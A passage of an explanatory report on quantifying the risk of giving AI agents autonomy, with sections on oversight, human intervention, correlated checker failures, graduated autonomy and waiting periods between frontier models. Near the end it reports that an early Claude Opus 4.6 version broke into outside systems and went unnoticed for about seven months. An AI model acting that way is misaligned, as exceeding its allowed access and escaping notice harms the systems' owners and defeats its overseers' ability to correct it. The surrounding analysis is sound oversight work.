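
The formula holds if only failures cause harm, if a failure that does no harm adds nothing to the risk, and if the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation.

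Human intervention can break the first assumption. If an employee wrongly reverses 1% of the agent's correct changes, at a cost of $500 each time, that adds about $5 per change, which the formula leaves out. Srivastava and Sah themselves question the third assumption. A firm may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, which lowers its failure rate, or give it so many decisions that it handles more unusual cases, which raises the rate.

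Srivastava and Sah also offer a shortcut, which sets the chance of harm equal to the chance that the system carries out a faulty decision. The shortcut is valid only if harm is certain once the system has acted. Harm is certain after the agent's wrong deletions, but not after its wrong traffic changes, which take effect at once but do no harm for about ten minutes. The shortcut would count every wrong traffic change as harmful, even if the employee reversed it in time.

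They also argue that when failures are very likely to lead to harm, money spent on oversight brings a higher return than money spent on a better model, but the formula does not support this. Halving either probability halves the loss, so the better investment depends on which is cheaper to halve.

### The worst score, the average and the product

Srivastava and Sah set the automation level A by scoring three things from 0 to 1. The first score is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves the system's decision and 1 if the system decides alone. The second rises as it becomes harder for people to override the system, and the third rises as they take longer to detect failures. Srivastava and Sah use the highest score as A, reasoning that one weak point is enough to allow harm.

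This rule is awkward for agents because any system that decides alone scores 1 on the first scale, which makes A 1 regardless of the other two scores. The database agent's traffic changes and deletions would both score 1, although people can reverse only the traffic changes. A better alarm would not lower either score.

Srivastava and Sah mention averaging and multiplying the three scores as alternatives. Averaging lets a good score make up for a bad one. Multiplying makes the whole estimate zero if any one score is zero, even if nobody could detect or reverse a mistake.

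When we use probabilities instead of scores, the right way to combine them depends on how the safeguards work together. In the earlier comparison of the time available with the time needed, the employee had a 13.4% chance of being too late. Suppose that in drills with unfamiliar faults, employees also misjudge the problem in 20% of cases, even with plenty of time.

| Way of combining 13.4% and 20% | Result | When it is correct |
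|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 2.7% | Harm requires both failures, and they are independent |
| Average them | 16.7% | Only by coincidence |
| Take the worse one | 20% | Every late response is also a misjudged one |
| 1 − (1 − 0.134)(1 − 0.20) | 30.7% | Either failure is enough for harm, and they are independent |

An employee has to respond both quickly and correctly, so the last row applies and intervention fails in about 31% of cases. The worst-score rule is less cautious than it sounds, because here it gives the lowest failure rate that is logically possible. The highest possible rate is 33.4%, which would require that no response is both late and misjudged.

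The expected loss is now 0.001 × 0.307 × $100,000, or about $31 per change instead of $100. If the agent makes 2,600 changes a year, the employee reduces the expected yearly loss from $260,000 to about $80,000.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers use an AND gate when several failures must happen together, and multiply their probabilities. They use an OR gate when any one failure is enough, and apply the formula in the last row of the table. In the database example, the firm loses orders if the agent makes a wrong change AND intervention fails, and intervention fails if the employee is too late OR misjudges the problem. The tree gives the same answer as before, about 3 losses in 10,000 changes, but building it requires the assessor to decide how each pair of failures combines.

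Fault trees can also be useful when nobody knows how often the software fails. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, assumes that the software always fails, then calculates the probability of an accident. This probability depends only on the remaining safeguards, so it is an estimate of the intervention failure probability. Smith uses it to check the software's military control category. If the accident is certain, the software is probably in category 1. A probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million suggests category 2, and a lower one suggests category 3.

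Smith assumes that operators fail once in 1,000 attempts. The database employee fails 31% of the time, about 300 times as often, which falls in the range where Smith would look more closely before choosing between categories 1 and 2. An assessor who used the standard 1-in-1,000 figure in the tree would have put the agent's traffic changes clearly in category 2.

A tree includes only the failures that someone thought of. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that AI systems can cause harm even when every part works as intended. For example, the agent might send traffic to the least busy server just as a maintenance program shuts that server down because it has little traffic. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts map who or what controls each process and look for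 ways that control could be lost. STPA does not produce a probability, but an assessor could use it to find missing branches before calculating one.

### AURA's weighted average

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a score from 0 to 100 for each action an agent might take. A language model, with help from people, rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. AURA then takes a weighted average:

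score = 100 × Σ (weight × rating) / Σ weight

If a dimension covers several situations, its rating is itself a weighted average. In a sample scheme, the agent may act alone when the risk score is below 30, needs some safeguards from 30 to 60, and must refer the action to a person above 60.

In the paper's example, an agent is about to submit someone's personal details to an untrusted website. The action scores 58, just below the level for referral, although its rating for consent alone is 0.80. The agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user before continuing.

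The average can hide one serious risk among several minor ones. Suppose an assessor rates the database agent's deletions 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 each for consent, privacy, fairness and knock-on effects. With equal weights the score is 28 out of 100, which is low enough for the agent to permanently delete records without asking anyone. Unequal weights can make this worse. One scheme that Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest gives only 10% of the weight to risks specific to the action, so a risk in that group could never add more than 10 points.

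AURA partly remedies this by measuring how much the ratings vary. The deletion's ratings have a concentration of 72 on AURA's scale from 0 to 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when a low score comes with high variation, which a firm would miss if it used only the score.

AURA can help a firm decide which of hundreds of possible actions to study more closely. But a score of 60 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 30, and Satta Chiris and Mishra do not test whether actions with higher scores cause more harm. A firm should therefore not let an agent act unattended just because an action has a low score. Any irreversible action should be referred to a person or restricted by an enforced limit, whatever its average score.

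### Where predictability enters

The expected-loss formula has no term for predictability, and an assessor shouldn't add one. An agent that fails once in 1,000 changes fails just as often whether or not anyone can foresee the failures. Multiplying the loss by a "predictability score" of 0.8 would reduce the estimate by a fifth without preventing any failures.

Predictability lowers the loss when people use it to decide what to check. Suppose an employee has time to review a tenth of the agent's traffic changes before they take effect, and catches 80% of the errors among them. If the firm picks the changes at random, the employee catches 8% of all errors and the expected loss falls from $31 to $28. If a forecasting program can pick the tenth so that it contains 60% of all errors, the employee catches 48% of all errors and the expected loss falls to $16.

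The $16 estimate is probably too low, because the remaining errors are the ones the program did not predict, and employees may also find these harder to recognise. If intervention failed in 40% of them instead of 31%, the expected loss would be about $21. The assessor should therefore measure the intervention failure probability again after the forecasts are introduced.

### The Knight Capital failure

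Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, a firm that carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost $440 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. The software was conventional, so engineers could trace the cause afterwards, but staff could not find it in time. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets.

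Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

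| Time on 1 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts sending emails that name the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 before the market opens and do not act on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| Minutes later | The New York Stock Exchange contacts Knight |
| 9:58 | Trading volume on the exchange peaks at six times its recent average |
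| While orders continue | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then develop the same fault |
| About 10:15 | The faulty trading ends |

The exchange's call and the trading volumes come from Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

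Little of this could be undone. The Trade, a financial magazine, reported that the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, put the loss at about $10 million a minute and wrote that it appeared to arise when Knight sold the overpriced shares back into the market. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported a final loss of $461.1 million. Knight survived through a $400 million rescue that gave the new investors about 73% of the company (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

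The rate of $10 million a minute is an average, so it is a poor guide to how much a faster stop would have saved. At that rate, five minutes of trading would have cost about $49 million, but the true figure was probably lower because trading volume was still rising.

Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the market opening, but it had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but no control stopped the orders automatically. They then misjudged the cause, and their repair spread the fault, so faster reactions alone would not have been enough.

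### What a single loss can establish

Srivastava and Sah rate Knight's automation at about 0.9 and its maximum possible loss at $500 million, then work backwards from the actual loss:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

P(F) ≈ 0.98

They conclude that each installation of new software had a 98% chance of failure. This does not follow, because the left side of the formula should be an average over many installations, but they used the result of only one. To estimate the failure rate, they needed to know how many installations Knight had carried out and how many had failed. If one in 100 had failed like this, the rate would have been 1%.

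The 0.9 is also a problem because it is a score for how automated the system was, while the formula needs the probability that a failure becomes harm. Srivastava and Sah have no rule for converting one into the other, and their examples differ. In an example about loan applications, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 85%, and a score of 0.1 to 15%. In the Knight example, a score of 0.3 corresponds to 15%. They acknowledge that the relationship between automation and harm is still unknown.

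Finally, the formula requires the average severity of harm, but $500 million is an estimated maximum. Using the actual loss of $440 million as the severity would have given a failure probability of 111%, which is impossible.

The error affects their advice about spending. They calculate that better oversight would have reduced the expected loss by 83%, to about $74 million. The 83% comes entirely from their assumption that oversight would lower the chance of harm from 90% to 15%, but the saving in dollars also depends on the failure rate. At a failure rate of 98%, oversight would save about $367 million per installation. At 1%, it would save $3.75 million. If Knight installed new software only once a year, that might not cover the $1–5 million a year they assume oversight costs.

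The case still supports the more general point that a failure can become a disaster because nothing interrupts it. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. It also found that a check by a second technician could have prevented the failure. The case therefore gives no reason to prefer better oversight to better testing.

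### Counting the same safeguard twice

An estimate can be too low because the assessor has counted the same safeguard twice. Suppose the firm took its rate of one wrong traffic change in 1,000 from a log of changes that led to lost orders. The log leaves out errors that employees corrected in time, so the rate already includes the benefit of intervention. Multiplying by 0.307 to account for intervention again gives an expected loss of $31, when the true figure is $100. As with drift, the assessor needs a rate that includes all the agent's errors, even those that employees later corrected.

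Checks by colleagues cause a similar problem because they can be counted twice. The NRC warns that its standard error rates come from people who had already checked their own work or had a colleague check it, so an analyst who lowers those rates because the crew checks its work counts the checking again. The NRC gives credit for recovering from a mistake only if there is a way to undo it, a sign that something is wrong, someone responsible for noticing that sign and enough time left. A wrong deletion by the database agent doesn't qualify because it can't be undone.

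An assessor can also count a late repair twice, as a successful intervention and as a reduction in the cost of the harm. An employee who restores the old routes after twelve minutes reduces that cost but does not prevent the harm. The assessor should account for the lower cost when estimating the average of $100,000 and still count the intervention as a failure.

### Failures with a shared cause

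Multiplying the probabilities of two failures understates the chance of both happening if one makes the other more likely. At Knight Capital, staff relied on a monitoring program that fell behind when trading was heavy and then gave inaccurate reports. The large volume of faulty orders therefore caused the loss and made it harder for staff to notice.

The database firm could have the same weakness if its agent and its alarm both read traffic figures from one program. When that program breaks, the agent makes a wrong change and the alarm stays silent. Suppose this happens in a fifth of the agent's failures, and that nobody can intervene in time without the alarm. In the other four-fifths, intervention fails 30.7% of the time as before:

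0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.307 ≈ 0.446

The expected loss rises from $31 to about $45 per change. Training the employee would not help with the shared fault. Even a perfect employee could reduce the loss only to $20, so the firm should first give the alarm its own source of data.

Shared causes matter even more for systems that appear to have many backups. In Smith's fault trees, two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 attempts fail together once in 100 million. If 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in a million attempts, a hundred times as often.

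*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies a similar formula to groups of AI agents that vote on an answer:

group error rate = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent)

Here p is the error rate of one agent and ρ measures how strongly the agents' errors are correlated. The paper concludes that eleven agents with a 5% error rate could have a correlation of about 0.99 and still make only 3.4 errors per million tasks. But under its own formula, the group would err on about 4.95% of tasks (0.99 × 5%), which is hardly better than one agent. Even eleven fully independent agents would reach a wrong majority about 6 times in a million, and a correlation of only 0.01 would raise that to about 500.

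A second AI model used to check the first is not necessarily independent of it, even if another company made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) recommends treating the correlation between checkers' errors as potentially high when the checkers share a model family, a prompt or a source of documents, unless measurements justify a lower figure. For the database firm, the relevant measurement is the share of the agent's real errors that the checker misses. If the checker misses 10% of errors on a general test but 40% of the agent's, the assessor should use 40%.

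NRC guidance sets out a formal procedure for judging dependence between human errors. Analysts first decide whether two errors are independent or completely dependent. For cases in between, they make a rough or detailed estimate, which raises the probability of the second error to reflect how the first has changed the situation. For example, an employee who has just restored the wrong route may be more likely to misread the next alarm.

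### A range instead of a single figure

Each figure behind the $45 estimate is uncertain. If the firm found 3 wrong changes in 3,000 trials, the 95% range for the failure rate is about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. If the alarm was silent in 2 of the 10 failures the firm has studied, the 95% range for the true share of failures with no alarm is about 3% to 56%, which puts the intervention failure probability between 32% and 69%. The firm thinks the average cost of harm is between $50,000 and $200,000.

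| | Low | Estimate used above | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes per 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Chance that intervention fails | 32% | 45% | 69% |
| Average cost of harm | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per change | $3 | $45 | $400 |

The range from $3 to $400 is too wide, because the three values are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest. An assessor can instead draw each value at random, multiply the three and repeat this thousands of times. If the values are independent and lognormally distributed, 95% of the results fall between about $8 and $170.

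Unlike a single figure of $45, the range also helps the firm decide what to measure next. About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the failure rate, so further trials of the agent would narrow the range more than further drills for the employees.

Even this range assumes that the trials resembled real work. If the trials left out 2% of real work, the failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, as in the earlier example of flawed trials, and the expected loss would be about $940 per change. The assessor should report that possibility separately from the range.

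An average can also hide how bad a single loss might be. The $100,000 could mean that every harmful change costs about that much, or that one in 20 costs $2 million and the rest cost almost nothing. The average is the same in both cases, but a small firm might survive only the first. In October 2011, Knight lost $7.5 million by mistakenly trading on test data, and it fixed only the fault that caused that loss. Ten months later, it lost about sixty times as much in one morning.

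## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

Once a firm has estimated the risk of an action, it can allow the action, allow it under conditions or refuse it. Sometimes the estimate is enough to decide. The database agent's rerouting has an expected loss of $45 per traffic change, or about $117,000 a year at 2,600 changes a year. The firm should allow rerouting if it saves $1 million a year and refuse it if it saves $10,000. But if it saves $150,000, the estimate is too uncertain to decide, because the range of $8 to $170 per change means a yearly loss of about $21,000 to $440,000. The firm then needs a rule based on things it knows better, such as whether people can reverse the action and how long they have to decide.

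### Five criteria for each action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes such a rule for software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and search it for flaws. It has five criteria:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility is whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- Time-criticality compares the time within which someone must decide with the time a competent reviewer needs.
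- Verifiability is whether something independent of the agent, such as a conventional program, can check the action.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could influence the information behind the action, or whether the action affects the safeguards themselves.

Together they determine the highest level of autonomy the agent may have for that action. Level 0, at which a person does the work, is below the four levels in the table.

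| Level | What the agent may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Act alone, with people informed afterwards or not at all | Undoing is automatic and fast, harm is small, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence |
| 3 | Act alone within limits set in advance, while a person can halt it and later checks a sample | The action is reversible or independently checkable and there is too little time for review, or it meets all but one of the conditions for level 4 |
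| 2 | Act once a person has approved the specific action | Harm is large or hard to reverse, and there is time for review |
| 1 | Advise a person, who decides and acts | No good independent check exists, and harm is large or attackers have influence |

People keep some decisions at every level of autonomy, including whether to change the agent's goal, widen its limits, replace its model, switch off a safeguard or accept the remaining risk. Ghanem wants a named person to be accountable for these decisions.

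The rule does not favour human involvement for its own sake. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. Ghanem would let an agent search for flaws at level 4 if it works on an isolated copy, but would require a person to approve each attack on a live system.

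### The decision window and the review time

The time criterion is a ratio:

decision window / time a competent reviewer needs

If the ratio is below 1, nobody can approve each action in time, so the firm must choose between level 3 and not automating the action. (Ghanem calls time-criticality "high" in this case, although the ratio is low.)

Even when the ratio is above 1, the employee can be too late. This happens in about 13% of cases for wrong traffic changes, where the ratio is about 1.7. The assessor should therefore compare a short window with a slow review, for example the window that 95% of cases exceed with the time within which 95% of reviews finish.

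The ratio must also account for the number of decisions. If an employee has 24 seconds for each proposed merge and a competent review takes two minutes, the ratio is 0.2. Ghanem would not count this employee's reviews as oversight at all. Warning signs include a growing queue, reviews much shorter than the task requires, and a reviewer who never rejects anything from an agent known to make mistakes.

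Ghanem argues that checking a sample of well-limited actions catches more errors than hurried approval of everything. This depends on how many errors hurried approval catches. In a four-hour morning, the employee could spend two minutes on each of 120 of the 600 proposals. If the employee caught 80% of the errors in that sample, that would be 16% of all errors, and hurried approval would be better if it caught more. A careful sample may still be more useful if it reveals a pattern that the firm can correct. The firm can compare the two methods by planting errors and counting how many each method catches.

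### Delaying, reversing or withholding a deletion

The agent's permanent deletions could cost the firm $4 million. If a deletion takes five seconds and a review takes two minutes, the ratio of deletion time to review time is about 0.04. But the agent doesn't have to delete a record that quickly, since deleting a closed account can wait a few days. The firm has three options.

The firm can delay the deletion until an employee approves it, which is level 2. Reviewing 500 deletions a week at two minutes each would take about 17 hours. The firm should not let a deletion go ahead automatically after a fixed delay. With a 24-hour delay, a deletion requested on Friday evening would become permanent on Saturday evening, before anyone returned to work.

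The firm can make the deletion reversible by hiding the record and keeping a locked copy for 30 days. If trials show that restoring a record is quick and automatic, a wrong deletion does little harm. The billing system can also independently confirm that the account is closed. If the only remaining concern is that a fraudster could email a request to close someone else's account, the action would meet all but one of the conditions for level 4 and qualify for level 3. But the copy must expire because the firm has promised to erase former customers' data, so a mistake that nobody notices within 30 days would be permanent.

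If the firm can neither wait nor keep a copy, it should remove the agent's permission to delete accounts. The agent could still list accounts for an employee to delete.

Ghanem's level 3 allows an action that is reversible *or* independently checkable when there is too little time for review. Read literally, this would let the agent permanently delete records without approval if a separate program checked the deletions. But Ghanem also describes level 3 as covering reversible actions with limited consequences. This reading is safer because the literal one would let a firm qualify its agent for more autonomy by making a dangerous action faster.

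The independent check needs its own test. Ghanem divides the percentage of the agent's errors that the checker misses by the percentage of errors from other sources that it misses. A result near 1 suggests that the checker does not share the agent's blind spots. A checker that misses 40% of the agent's errors but only 10% of others scores 4, so it deserves little credit. But a checker that misses 90% of both kinds also scores 1, even though it misses most errors, so the firm should also set a maximum miss rate.

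Ghanem lets each organisation define "high" and "low", so two firms could treat the same deletion differently. The main claims behind the rule are also hypotheses that Ghanem proposes for others to test.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI rather than individual actions. It lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the European Commission can add to the list. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider, among other criteria, how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override a decision that may lead to harm, and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. A firm cannot remove a use from the list just by adding an override button.

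Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes its aim to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article does not specify how quickly the system must stop or what share of errors overseers must catch. A firm would need to run drills and plant errors to find out whether its oversight is effective.

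These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, they will now begin on 2 August 2028.

Correcting addresses is probably not a high-risk use of the database agent. If the firm used the agent, with the same model and permissions, to judge whether customers could have credit, the Act's strictest duties short of a ban would apply.

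Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest matching the form of oversight to the level of risk. People would take part in each decision when the risk is medium or high, and monitor the system when the risk is low. They acknowledge that review can cause harmful delays in emergencies. A scheme based on risk alone does not settle how to handle an action that is both dangerous and too fast to approve. Ghanem's ratio identifies such actions, and the firm then limits or withholds them. Kandikatla and Radeljić also cite a more basic objection by Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight such policies require, and that the policies therefore give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy.

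### Banning unpredictable weapons

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a stricter rule for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It recommended that "unpredictable autonomous weapon systems should be expressly ruled out", so poor predictability would be enough to reject a weapon. The Committee counts a system as unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects.

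Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so there is no obvious line between predictable and unpredictable weapons. They would weigh it together with four determinants of risk, which they adapt from climate research:

| Determinant | Examples for a weapon |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Its explosive power, range, autonomy and ability to adapt, which makes it less predictable |
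| Exposure | The civilians, soldiers, buildings and water supplies within its reach |
| Vulnerability | How badly it could affect them, for instance because they cannot leave the area |
| Response | Remote deactivation, a limit on where or how long it operates, and outside audits |

Human intervention belongs under response. A long-range mission can weaken it, because operators know less about the situation and have less time to respond.

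Blanchard and colleagues then combine the severity of harm with its likelihood in a grid. The boundaries matter because, in their illustrative version, a 10% chance of serious harm counts as negligible and a 30% chance counts as high. Few people would call a one-in-ten chance of serious harm to civilians negligible, and Blanchard and colleagues describe the grid as a starting point that needs refinement.

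Their adjustment for weak knowledge is more useful. If the evidence behind a low probability is weak, the assessor can treat the event like a well-evidenced one in the next probability band up. The 10% chance of serious harm would then count as high. This suits opaque systems, where a low estimate often means only that nobody has seen a failure yet.

Finally, they compare the harm to a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, with the benefit of using the weapon:

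weight = (interference with the principle × value of the principle) / (importance of the benefit × value of the benefit)

Suppose the interference scores 4, the importance of the benefit scores 2, and the two values at stake count equally. The weight is 4 divided by 2, or 2, which favours protecting the principle. A government that scored its military benefit at 8 would get 0.5 and could reach the opposite conclusion. Blanchard and colleagues assign no numbers because there is no agreement on them, and they leave the balance to an international forum.

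Both positions require someone to choose a threshold, since the Red Cross's includes the word "sufficiently". They still differ on whether other safeguards can make up for poor predictability. A time limit or a boundary enforced by the weapon's hardware might, because it works even if no one foresees the error. Remote deactivation is a weaker substitute, because an operator who cannot predict when the weapon will fail may not be ready to deactivate it.

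### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

Many developers and public bodies now favour graduated autonomy for agents. People approve most actions at first, and the firm relaxes this requirement as the agent proves reliable. The amount of oversight also depends on how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, wants organisations to define when agents need approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when the agent behaves unusually, and wherever users have set a boundary.

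Graduated autonomy lets a firm gather evidence about a new agent before trusting it. It also spares employees from approving thousands of routine actions forever, which would wear down their attention.

The main objection is that a good record may not cover rare failures. Suppose employees carefully check 2,000 of the database agent's proposed merges and find no errors. If a dangerous situation arises only once in 10,000 proposals, there is an 82% chance that the 2,000 included none (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). The clean record would then provide no evidence of how the agent handles such a situation.

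Employees may also approve wrong merges without noticing, so the firm should base the decision on careful checks rather than on how rarely employees reject a proposal.

Graduated autonomy can still work despite these problems, but they limit where a firm should use it. For merges that employees can reverse, the firm could move from checking every proposal to checking a fifth and then a twentieth, and return to full approval after a serious error. A good record on merges does not justify relaxing approval for permanent deletions, because the first failure after approval ends may be of a kind that the record did not cover, and the firm could not undo it.

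### Waiting periods between AI models

Time to intervene also matters when one AI model helps to build the next. If a model has an undiscovered flaw, its work could affect its successor before people can correct the flaw. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026).

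*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this in November with proposals for legislation. One was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

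Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time.

Critics calculate that these waits would slow AI development only a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the idea but wants a longer period. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

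| Waiting period | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

They explain that researchers would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Even 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain. But both analyses use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also calls the estimates highly uncertain.

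Some critics reject the approach altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than slow down slightly. Lifland would pause AI research and development and seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that leading AI companies may want regulation to keep out new competitors.

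A waiting period can be measured by the intervention time it provides, as well as by how much it delays superintelligence. It is long enough if people can find a serious flaw and act on it before the wait ends. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, so a 90-day wait would have ended long before anyone knew. Testers looking for such behaviour might have found it sooner, but nobody has shown that 14, 60 or 90 days is enough.

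The effect of a wait also depends on when it starts and what it blocks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published shortly before Amodei's proposal, suggests starting the clock when a developer files a digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor. This would prevent the developer from testing one version and then using another that had not completed the wait. Until the wait ended, the developer could use the model only for safety testing. Amodei's proposal restricts only the model's use in improving future models. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 under annawang's proposal, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear.

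The proposal would let a developer continue training the model during the wait, because blocking training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could also allow early use in an emergency, for instance if a corrected model was needed to counter a harmful one.

### When to reassess

Permission for an agent depends on the model, tools, permissions and people that the assessor examined. If any of these changes, the firm should repeat the affected measurements before relying on the old decision:

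| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The error rate, the pattern of errors and the independence of any checker | Trials on the test copy and tests with planted errors |
| New tool | The list of actions, and the limits on them | The classification of actions, and attempts to get around each limit |
| New permission | The worst likely loss and whether people can reverse it | The choice of autonomy level, and a trial restoration |
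| Fewer overseers | The time people need and the share of errors they catch | Unannounced drills on the least favourable shift |

A firm can easily miss a change of model if the supplier updates the agent automatically. The permission system could record which version the assessor approved and require approval for every action if the version changes. Ghanem recommends measuring a checker's independence again whenever the agent or the checker changes model or supplier or receives additional training. The firm should keep each result with the record of the limits it justified.

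Staffing changes are harder to notice because the agent stays the same. If two employees share 1,200 proposals in a morning and one leaves, the other has 12 seconds for each proposal instead of 24. Doubling the agent's work while keeping both employees would have the same effect, so the firm should set a maximum workload as a condition of the permission.

Small changes can also add up, even if none of them seems to justify a new assessment. The proposal by annawang therefore compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, not with the version immediately before it. The database firm could likewise compare each update with the last version it assessed. If five updates each double the number of records the agent can change with one command, no single update may look alarming, but together they increase that number 32 times.
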